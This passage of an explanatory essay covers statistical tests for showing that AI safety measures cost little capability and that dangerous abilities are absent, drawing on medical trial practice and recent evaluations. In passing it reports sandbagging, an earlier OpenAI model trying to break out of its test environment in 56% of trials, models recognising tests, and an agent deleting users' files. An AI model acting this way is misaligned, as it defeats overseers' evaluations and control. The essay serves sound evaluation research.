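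Each new filter or round of training may improve safety and pass a capability test against the previous version, yet the total loss of capability may still be large. A developer could divide a 2-point allowance among ten measures, but each test would then have a margin of 0.2 points and need about 100 times as many tasks as a test with a 2-point margin. The developer would need fewer tasks to compare the system that has all the measures with the original reference system, and could add a comparison with the best version so far in case capability has improved.

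Testing the measures together also catches costs that arise only in combination. Anthropic says that its instruction about shorter answers hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes, so testing that instruction alongside different ones might have missed the harm.

### What a pass can cover

No benchmark covers everything a general-purpose AI system can do. An intervention might pass non-inferiority tests on coding, maths and biology and still ruin the system's ability to use Welsh. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that an intervention "preserves capabilities", but it can still support a narrower claim.

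Testers can narrow the gap by drawing tasks at random from real use, with users' permission, instead of choosing a few subjects. The sample can then include kinds of work that no benchmark covers. Rare tasks remain a problem. If one request in 1,000 is in Welsh, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one. Losing the ability to handle Welsh would lower the average score by only 0.1 points, but it would make the system useless to people who rely on it for Welsh. If performance for such a group matters, it needs a separate test.

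The claim also depends on how hard the developer tried to get the best performance from each system. The FDA guideline warns that the wrong dose can make a drug comparison unfair. If patients get too little of the established drug, a weak new drug may look just as good. Similarly, if the reference system has little time to reason and no tools, it may not show the ability that the intervention damages. The developer should give both systems the best prompts, tools and time limits that users are likely to have, and put equal effort into tuning each system's prompts.

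The claim should also state test conditions such as session length. A developer might write: "On 1,000 coding tasks drawn at random from last month's requests, in new sessions with full tools and high reasoning effort, the data rule out a loss of 3 points." That claim doesn't cover sessions that users resume after an hour, so the developer would need a separate test for people who mostly work that way.

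## What changes when the feared effect is a harm?

A developer who wrongly concludes that a safety intervention doesn't reduce capability gives users a somewhat weaker system, but wrongly concluding that a change causes no harm may get somebody hurt. The second mistake is usually worse, so the test for ruling out harm should be harder to pass, even though the algebra is the same for both claims.

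Harm is usually measured as a rate that should stay low, such as the share of answers that give dangerous advice. Let H be the rate with the change minus the rate without it, so a positive H means more harm. The null hypothesis is H ≥ δ, and the developer can reject it if the upper confidence bound on H is below δ.

A developer may also want to claim that a system lacks a dangerous ability. The developer then compares the system's success rate p on dangerous tasks with a fixed threshold p₀, so the test needs no reference system. The null hypothesis is p ≥ p₀.

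Both tests start by assuming that the harm is real, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. That seems fair, because the developer gains from a release and decides how thoroughly to test, while other people bear much of the harm if the test is too weak.

### Six failures against one

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a short description of the user's current state, such as how focused or steady the user was. One version also gave the models instructions for adapting their answers to that state. Human raters checked the answers for safety failures. In one scenario, the user suddenly shows signs of a stroke, and a model fails if it advises waiting until tomorrow.

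The raters found 6 failures in 72 cases with the adaptation and 1 in 72 without it, an increase of 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to +15.7, p = 0.116). The researchers claim neither that the adaptation makes answers less safe nor that it is safe, although they work for the company that developed the description of the user's state and could have conveniently reported "no significant increase in safety failures".

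They are right not to claim a safety cost. With one failure in the plain version, the adapted version would have needed at least eight failures for Fisher's exact test to give p below 0.05. The study's three other versions had six failures in 216 cases, or 2.8%, so the plain version's 1.4% may have been partly luck. Eight of the study's 13 failures came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 72 cases in each version came from at most 30 scenarios, so they aren't independent.

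They are also right not to claim that the adaptation is safe. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase, calculated by the same method as their interval, is about 14 points, so the adaptation could pass only with a margin larger than that. A 14-point margin is ten times the plain version's failure rate. The best estimate is that failures became six times as common.

Since the burden of proof is on the developer, an inconclusive result means the adaptation hasn't passed. If the true failure rate is 1.4% in both versions, ruling out a 2-point increase with 80% power would take roughly 420 independent cases per version, and ruling out a 1-point increase would take about 1,700.

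The adaptation cut the price of answering single questions by 22% to 47%, depending on the model. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call this a change in resource use rather than a gain in efficiency, because they haven't shown that the cheaper answers are non-inferior in correctness.

### Choosing the error rate and the margin

How strict the test should be depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur uses a ratio L, the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the system makes sense only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, the evidence has to reduce them by a factor of at least L × O.

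Suppose L is 100 and the starting odds are even. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a tester needs 915 harmless answers in a row to cut the odds of the higher rate a hundredfold. If the rate is either 0.01% or 0.005%, the tester needs about 92,000.

The same reasoning gives an error rate for a non-inferiority test. If the change either adds harm of exactly δ or adds none, a pass multiplies the odds of harm by α/power, where α is the chance of wrongly passing the harmful change. Releasing it after a pass is therefore sensible only if

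α ≤ power / (L × O).

With 80% power and even odds, the usual α of 5% is strict enough as long as a wrong release is no more than 16 times as bad as a needless delay. If it is 100 times as bad, α has to be 0.8% or less.

A stricter error rate requires fewer extra cases than a tighter margin. By the sample-size formula used earlier, cutting α from 5% to 0.8% takes about 70% more cases, while halving δ takes four times as many. But a strict error rate can't make up for a margin that is too wide, because it only makes the developer surer that the harm is below a limit that is too high. Over a million conversations, a margin of 0.1 percentage points allows up to 1,000 extra harmful answers.

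Uplift is how much an AI system increases people's ability to do harm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters, and equivalence tests instead of relying on a finding of "no significant difference".

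They also want researchers to correct sparingly for testing many hypotheses, and to report p-values with and without correction. Correcting reduces false alarms but makes real harms harder to detect. In *PresenceBench*, correcting for the other safety comparisons raises the p-value from 0.116 to 0.579, although the failures are just as worrying.

Their example of an effect that matters is a fivefold increase in what people can do. That would be a wide margin, since a model that quadrupled people's success at a dangerous task would fall within it.

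### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind of uplift. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet.

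Four people with language models (5.2% of that group) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are consistent with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers planned for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group would succeed. Far fewer did, and at the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. If the true success rate is 6.6% in both groups, ruling out a doubling with 80% power would take about 365 people per group, nearly five times as many as took part.

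Other results suggest that the models helped a little. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of this group also reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

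Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. Whether the data support this depends on what counts as substantial, because the data make a threefold increase unlikely but don't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect an improvement and didn't set a limit in advance on how much uplift would be acceptable. They also note that there is no agreement on how much help to novices is meaningful.

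The result applies to models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived only in the last weeks of the study. The result doesn't rule out a large uplift from 2026 models. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

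### How many failed attempts show that an ability is absent?

At the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented a formal test for claims that a system can't do something dangerous. The tester chooses a threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes, k. The null hypothesis is that the true success rate is p₀ or more. The tester can reject it at the 5% level if a system with a success rate of exactly p₀ would succeed k times or fewer at most 5% of the time:

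Σ C(n, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials succeed. If the system never succeeds, the condition reduces to (1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, the same calculation as the earlier bound for 50 tasks with no flips. The table shows the smallest n that meets the condition, with the last row rounded.

| Threshold p₀ | No successes | One success | Two successes |
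|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,290 |

The smallest design is often a poor choice. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the system's true success rate is 0.2%. With 299 trials, a single success fails the test, so the system passes only about 55% of the time. With 628 trials, the tester can allow two successes, and the system passes about 87% of the time. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials after every unwelcome success raises the error rate above what the formula assumes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a version that allows early stopping and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

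A reanalysis of published evaluations found that several widely cited reports that models lacked an ability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

The threshold also has to account for repeated attempts. An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.05%, and showing this would take roughly 5,800 trials with no successes.

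### Trials that represent real effort

The formula treats p as a fixed number, but a system's success rate depends on the prompts, the tools and the user's skill. If testers stop after one question and real attackers spend a month, the test measures the wrong p. When developers argue that a system lacks an ability, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) therefore wants them to explain why their evaluation was good enough. For example, they could show that they took precautions against weak prompting and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

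A serious attempt may take many prompts. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial, because the prompts aren't independent. A second trial has to start again from the beginning.

Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries. By a measure of textual similarity, requests within the benchmarks resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, though, so this comparison can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

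Even a realistic test can become outdated, because people may later find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers should therefore show a large margin of safety. A model that fails every trial by a wide margin is more reassuring than one that repeatedly gets stuck on the last step, though both have zero successes. UK AISI similarly says that confidence in this kind of argument should fall as a system's results approach the threshold.

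No such test can support the claim that a system could never do something under any conditions. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) shows that testers who see only inputs and outputs can't in general establish worst-case properties, even for quite simple classes of model. Evaluators may not yet be able to support even the weaker claim that the success rate is below p₀ in stated conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

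### 1.8 before approval, 1.3 afterwards

Drug regulators have already tried to make companies rule out a harm. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) described how makers of new type 2 diabetes drugs should show that the drugs don't unacceptably raise the risk of heart attacks and similar events. The FDA later presented two limits to its advisers. The upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval, and below 1.3 to conclude that there was no unacceptable increase. The company could meet the second limit in a trial after approval.

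The two limits demand very different amounts of evidence. If the drug has no effect on risk and the two groups are the same size, the number of events needed is roughly

4 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / (ln δ)²

for 80% power, where δ is the largest acceptable risk ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. Ruling out a ratio of 1.8 takes about 91 events, and ruling out 1.3 takes about 456. If 2% of patients have an event each year, the stricter limit needs nearly 23,000 patient-years of observation. The two-stage rule let patients use a drug after the smaller amount of evidence had excluded the largest risks, while the company collected the rest.

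When the FDA introduced the rule, it said that development wouldn't necessarily take longer if companies used a robust protocol, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients*. Critics objected to the size and cost of the trials. The agency withdrew the guidance in March 2020, and Pink Sheet's *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* called it "controversial". The replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), drops the two limits and puts more weight on how long patients take a drug and on testing it in a wider range of people. In May 2026 the FDA's website still listed it as a draft.

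RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reported that by 2020 none of the heart trials done under the old rule had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. Some of the trials found that the drugs reduced heart risk, which led the FDA to approve Jardiance and Victoza for preventing deaths from heart disease. Smaller trials might have missed that benefit, so the rule may have been less wasteful than it looks in hindsight. The lack of observed harm is still a good reason to relax the rule. In Kaur's formula, it lowers the starting odds that the next similar drug is harmful, so that drug needs less evidence to pass.

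### Acting before the harm is proven

OpenAI made a decision of this kind about its model Astra in August 2026. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level.

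Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored the model for risky actions during training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI treated the dangerous ability as present until the evidence excluded it, which is the same burden of proof as in a non-inferiority test. But this wasn't a formal test. The announcement gives no threshold rate, number of trials or confidence bound, and the definition of Critical leaves to judgement how many systems count as "many".

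On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Experts had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Under the opposite burden of proof, OpenAI could have carried on as before for more than three weeks with a model it later judged Critical. We can't tell from one case how often such caution is needed. But the decision would have been reasonable even if later tests had cleared the model, because a few weeks' delay does much less harm than a serious attack.

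The same post reports a reassuring result from tests that tempted models to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to break in 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Sol's attempts show that the tests can bring out this behaviour, so they have some assay sensitivity. The upper limit on Astra's true rate depends on the number of tests. Zero attempts in 20 independent tests would be consistent with a rate of up to 14%, and zero in 100 with a rate of up to 3%. Either result would be weaker evidence if Astra had recognised that it was being tested.

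### When proof costs too much

Requiring proof that something is harmless can also do harm. Patients may go without a useful drug while its maker checks whether it causes heart attacks. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. Vaccaro and colleagues, who favour strict tests, warn that repeating a full study with human participants too often could stall evaluation, because such studies take months and new models keep arriving.

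The objection is most serious when the change is itself a safety measure. Suppose a new filter prevents at least 0.8 dangerous answers per 100 requests, but the data are also consistent with it blocking urgent medical advice in 0.3 more requests per 100. If the developer has to prove that the filter does no harm, the filter fails, and users keep the old system, which is known to give more dangerous answers and never had to pass the same test.

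The developer can answer this objection by comparing the harms of both options. Even in the worst case consistent with the data, the filter is an improvement unless blocking a piece of medical advice is more than about 2.7 times as bad as giving a dangerous answer. The developer could then release the filter to a few users and collect more data, much as the FDA let companies meet the stricter limit after approval. The developer still has the burden of proof, but the test is whether the change does less harm than the alternative.

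This works less well for rare catastrophes. On paper, many small benefits could outweigh a disaster, but the estimate of the disaster's probability may be little more than a guess. Testing may not improve that guess much. By Kaur's calculation, it takes nearly 140,000 harmless answers to halve the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100,000 rather than half that. If developers can't run a test that large, they need to limit the damage in other ways, for instance by restricting who can use the dangerous ability. OpenAI did this with Astra, initially giving only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber capabilities.

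## How should many benchmarks, repeated looks and inconclusive results be handled?

Developers often run many benchmarks, check the scores before all the tasks have finished, or get a confidence interval that extends just past the margin. Each of these changes what a test result means.

### When every benchmark has to pass

Suppose a developer tests an intervention on ten benchmarks and will claim non-inferiority only if all ten pass. The developer doesn't need to make each test stricter to account for the number of tests. If the intervention causes an unacceptable loss on the coding benchmark, the developer can make the false overall claim only if the coding test wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. TOST needs no correction for the same reason.

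Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. Roger Berger developed it in a 1982 paper on inspecting goods that must meet several standards at once. Yuan's rule that all three tasks must pass is an example.

Requiring every test to pass reduces power. If an intervention is harmless and each of ten independent tests has 80% power, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, solve this by dividing the acceptable miss rate by the number of tests. For 80% power overall, the acceptable miss rate is 20%, so each of the ten tests is allowed 2% and needs 98% power. Overall power is then at least 80%, even if the benchmarks are correlated.

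The last column of the table assumes a 5-point margin, a 10% flip rate and no true loss.

| Benchmarks | Chance that all pass with 80% power each | Power each needs for 80% overall | Tasks per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 250 |
| 3 | 51% | 93% | 400 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 460 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 550 |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 630 |

With ten benchmarks, the total rises from about 2,500 tasks to about 5,500. The second column is too pessimistic if the benchmarks tend to pass or fail together, as they often will when they test similar skills.

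Requiring non-inferiority on every benchmark also gives developers a reason to test fewer, since each added benchmark is another chance to fail. They should therefore commit to a list of benchmarks before the runs and report the results for all of them.

### When one pass is enough

The opposite problem arises when a developer runs ten benchmarks and announces only those that pass. If the intervention causes a loss of exactly δ on all ten and the tests are independent, at least one passes about 40% of the time when each is tested at 5%. The developer can keep the chance of any false claim below 5% by using the Bonferroni correction, which tests each benchmark at 0.5% and so raises the cut-off for T from 1.645 to 2.58.

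If developers choose one main benchmark in advance, its result needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Krishnamachari advises researchers to pick a primary metric before the experiment and to report the secondary ones however they turn out. Test conditions need the same care. A developer could compare the systems at equal cost, equal energy use or equal time limits, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that these comparisons answer different questions. Running all of them and publishing only the most flattering result has the same problem as picking a benchmark after seeing the results.

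### Spotify's guardrails

Schultzberg and colleagues work at Spotify, which tests changes to its app by giving them to some users while others keep the old version. A change should improve the company's success metrics and must not lower its guardrail metrics by more than a margin. In their example, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play, and minutes of podcasts are a guardrail in case the extra music replaces podcasts.

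Their basic rule is to release a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test. The guardrail tests need no multiple-comparison correction because all of them must pass, but the success tests do because one significant improvement is enough. For a safety intervention with two safety metrics and nine capability benchmarks, you would test each safety metric at the 2.5% level and each benchmark at the 5% level, and plan for 98% power on all of them.

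Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric gets significantly worse. That is too strict for many safety interventions. It would block the earlier example that passed at a margin of 3 points with a statistically significant loss of 1.5 points. A developer who has already decided to accept a 3-point loss for the safety benefit should report the smaller loss, but has no reason to reject the intervention because of it.

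### Adding tasks until the test passes

Suppose a developer sets a margin of 3 points and runs 400 tasks with and without the intervention. With it, the model fails 22 tasks it otherwise passes and passes 18 it otherwise fails. The observed difference is −1.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 and a lower confidence bound of −3.6. Because that bound is below −3, the test narrowly fails to show non-inferiority, and the obvious next step is to run more tasks and test again.

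Testing repeatedly without a plan as results come in raises the error rate. If the true loss is exactly 3 points, the observed loss will drift above and below 3. A developer who stops at the first pass but continues after each failure gets several chances to pass when the observed loss happens to be small. The table shows how often an intervention with a loss of exactly δ passes if the developer tests at 5% after each of several equal batches.

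| Number of looks | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 21% |

A developer who keeps retesting is certain to pass eventually, even with new tasks each time. Three separate attempts give a 14% chance of at least one false pass, so publishing only the successful attempt nearly triples the error rate.

Clinical trialists often use group-sequential limits when they need to look at results early. The researcher fixes the number of looks in advance and, at each one, uses a higher cut-off for T than a single look would need, so that the total chance of a false pass stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same cut-off at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls with each look. These are the cut-offs for five looks.

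| Tasks so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 3.92 |
| 800 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 2.77 |
| 1,200 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| 1,600 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 2,000 | 1.645 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

In the example, T is 1.27 after 400 tasks, so the developer would continue testing under either plan. Pocock's limits make an early pass easier, but the developer must plan for roughly 20% to 25% more tasks in case the test runs to the end. With the O'Brien–Fleming limits, the final test is almost as easy to pass as an ordinary one, and the maximum number of tasks grows by only a few percent.

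A confidence sequence is more flexible because it lets the developer look at the results as often as they like and stop for any reason. An ordinary 95% lower bound is correct 95% of the time at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives a bound after every task, with a 95% chance that all of these bounds are correct. However, its interval is wider. With 1,000 tasks, 100 flips and no observed loss, the standard error is 1 point and the ordinary lower bound is −1.6 points. A common type of confidence sequence gives about −2.8 points, even if the developer has tuned it to be tightest at that sample size.

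Stopping an evaluation early because the intervention looks bad can't produce a false pass. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues check for deterioration ten times while the data come in, but run the non-inferiority tests only once, at the end. Developers could sensibly do the same, which would let them abandon a harmful intervention early without needing special cut-offs for the non-inferiority test.

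### What a Bayesian analysis adds

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the loss is below δ, which a non-inferiority test doesn't. It needs a prior, the probabilities assigned to different losses before seeing the data. The analysis combines the prior with the data to get a posterior, the updated probabilities.

The table shows the 400-task result under three priors. The flat prior treats all values of Δ as equally likely. The optimistic prior is a normal distribution centred on a loss of 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1, which might suit a developer whose past interventions of this kind caused very small losses. The pessimistic prior is centred on a loss of 4 points with a standard deviation of 2.

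| Prior | Chance of a loss below 3 points before the data | Below 2 points after the data | Below 3 points after the data | Below 4 points after the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | undefined | 73.7% | 89.7% | 97.1% |
| Optimistic | 99.4% | 94.6% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| Pessimistic | 30.9% | 45.1% | 75.3% | 93.2% |

With the flat prior, the probability that the loss is below 3 points is one minus the p-value of the non-inferiority test. Requiring a probability of 95% therefore gives the same verdict as testing at 5%, and checking the probability after every batch raises the false-pass rate just as repeating the test would.

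With the optimistic prior, the intervention passes easily at a margin of 3 points. But it would have passed with no data, because the prior already put the chance of an acceptable loss at 99.4%. That prior may be reasonable if the developer has measured many similar interventions, though a reader who doubts it learns little from the posterior. A reader who starts with the pessimistic prior learns more, since the chance of an acceptable loss rises from 31% to 75%, but still isn't convinced.

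The margin δ matters just as much as the prior. With the flat prior, the result passes the 95% standard at a margin of 4 points but not at 3. More data would bring the results under the three priors closer together, but researchers would still have to choose δ on other grounds.

Alessio Benavoli and colleagues recommended a similar method for comparing classifiers in a 2017 tutorial. They define a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, such as 1 percentage point of accuracy in either direction. For the 400 tasks, with a flat prior and a region of ±3 points, the analysis gives three probabilities: about a 10% chance that the intervention is worse by more than 3 points, an 89% chance that the systems are practically equivalent and a 1% chance that the intervention is better by more than 3 points. The probability of non-inferiority is the sum of the last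 two, about 90%. Reporting all three probabilities makes an inconclusive result easy to recognize.

Bayes factors measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They can support "no loss" directly, which a significance test can't do, but they depend heavily on the alternative hypothesis chosen. If the alternative is that any loss from 0 to 10 points is equally likely, the 400-task result favours zero loss by a factor of 2.8. If the alternative allows losses of up to 40 points, the factor rises to 11, because that alternative assigns probability to large losses that nobody expected and so predicts the result badly. A developer can therefore make "no loss" look well supported by comparing it with an implausible alternative.

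### Deciding without a verdict

"Non-inferiority not shown" describes the evidence, but it doesn't tell the developer whether to use the intervention. That decision also depends on the benefit.

Suppose the 400 tasks come from a test of the earlier coding agent, which attempts 10,000 tasks a day, and each failure adds 20 minutes of work. The intervention stops the agent from deleting users' files. The observed loss of 1 point would add about 33 hours of work a day, and the largest loss that the data don't exclude, 3.6 points, would add 120 hours. The table compares this extra work with three possible benefits, each a cautious estimate of the hours saved by not having to restore files.

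| Benefit (hours a day) | Net gain at the observed loss | Net gain at a 3.6-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | +127 | +40 |
| 60 | +27 | −60 |
| 20 | −13 | −100 |

If the benefit is 160 hours, the developer should adopt the intervention. Even the largest plausible loss is smaller than the benefit, so running more tasks is unlikely to change the decision, and users would lose more files while the developer waited. If the benefit is 20 hours, the developer should reject the intervention, even though the loss is far from statistically significant (p ≈ 0.64).

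The 60-hour case is harder because the decision depends on the prior. Expected value depends on the average of all the plausible losses. With a flat prior, the intervention produces a net gain of about 27 hours a day. With the pessimistic prior from the last table, the average loss is about 2.2 points, or 72 hours a day, so the intervention produces a net loss of 12 hours a day. Running more tasks is worthwhile here because the results could change the decision.

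A pass isn't enough to justify adoption either. An intervention that costs at most 2 points and prevents nothing is a bad deal.

There are good reasons to require a bound on the loss of capability or reward first. If developers can adopt an intervention after an inconclusive test, they have less reason to run a conclusive one. The benefit is also often harder to measure than the loss. In the medical-prompt study, changing the judge nearly halved the estimated safety gain, and that uncertainty would carry over into a calculation like the one above. Whoever designed the intervention usually estimates its benefit too, and may overestimate it.

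Small losses can also add up, as they do in bio-creep, and the total is harder to limit if none of them has been bounded. The losses may fall on people who don't benefit from the safety measure, such as users whose files were never at risk but who still get a less capable agent.

These objections are strongest when the benefit is speculative or about as large as the possible loss, but weak when the harm is serious and well documented, because insisting on a bound then leaves a known danger in place to avoid a possible loss of a few percentage points. A fair compromise is to write the decision rule before the test, including what will happen after an inconclusive result. Schultzberg and colleagues argue that without a written rule, teams in the same company can end up applying different standards. The rule could allow adoption only if a cautious estimate of the benefit exceeds the largest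 loss the test has not ruled out, and set a date by which the developer must have run enough tasks to bound the loss.

### What to report

Medicine has a detailed reporting standard for these tests. In 2012, Gilda Piaggio and colleagues published an extension of CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, that covers non-inferiority and equivalence trials. Under the extension, researchers should state the margin and the reason for it, base the sample size on that margin, and report the interval in relation to it. Schiller et al. (2012) explain that these trials are demanding to report because they need their own methods for design, analysis and interpretation.

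The 2012 extension is still the one to use. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* updated the main checklist and advises readers to use the existing extensions until they are updated to match.

Guidance for AI evaluations is newer and less specific. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft benchmark guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and asked for comments until the end of March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to measure (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies from ten members including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language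 Models* in July 2026. It advises evaluators to consider statistical power when they choose the number of tasks and trials. But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help a developer judge when a comparison supports a claim of no meaningful loss.

A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions they represent. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for luck in the choice of questions. If each system in the 400-task example gave the same answers every time it was run, the loss on those 400 tasks would be exactly 1 point, with no uncertainty. The intervention would therefore pass at a 3-point margin on benchmark accuracy but fail on generalized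 accuracy. Most users care about tasks that aren't in the benchmark, so the developer should normally report the wider interval, and should always say which kind of accuracy the reported interval describes.

For the 400-task example, a developer could write:

> On 400 coding tasks, with one run of each system per task, the intervention changed the solve rate by −1.0 points (90% interval for tasks of this kind: −3.6 to +1.6; 22 tasks lost, 18 gained). We set a margin of 3 points in advance. The interval includes losses of up to 3.6 points, so this result does not show non-inferiority.

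If the developer had planned for 1,000 tasks, and the intervention had lost 55 and gained 45, the observed difference would be the same but the result would pass:

> On 1,000 coding tasks, with one run of each system per task, the intervention changed the solve rate by −1.0 points (90% interval for tasks of this kind: −2.6 to +0.6; 55 tasks lost, 45 gained). The interval excludes losses greater than 2.6 points, and we fixed a margin of 3 points in advance, so this result shows non-inferiority.

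Both versions put the size of the loss first, as Krishnamachari recommends. He would put the test result last, because readers can't act on a p-value alone. If the intervention alters training, the developer should add the number of training runs per system and say whether the interval includes the variation between runs. The report should also list every benchmark in the original plan and say how many times anyone tested the results before the evaluation ended.

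The decision belongs in a separate sentence from the result, so that readers can accept the evidence and still disagree with the choice. After reporting the inconclusive result, the developer might add, "We have adopted the intervention anyway, because we estimate that it saves at least 160 hours of work a day and that a 3.6-point drop would lose us 120 hours."
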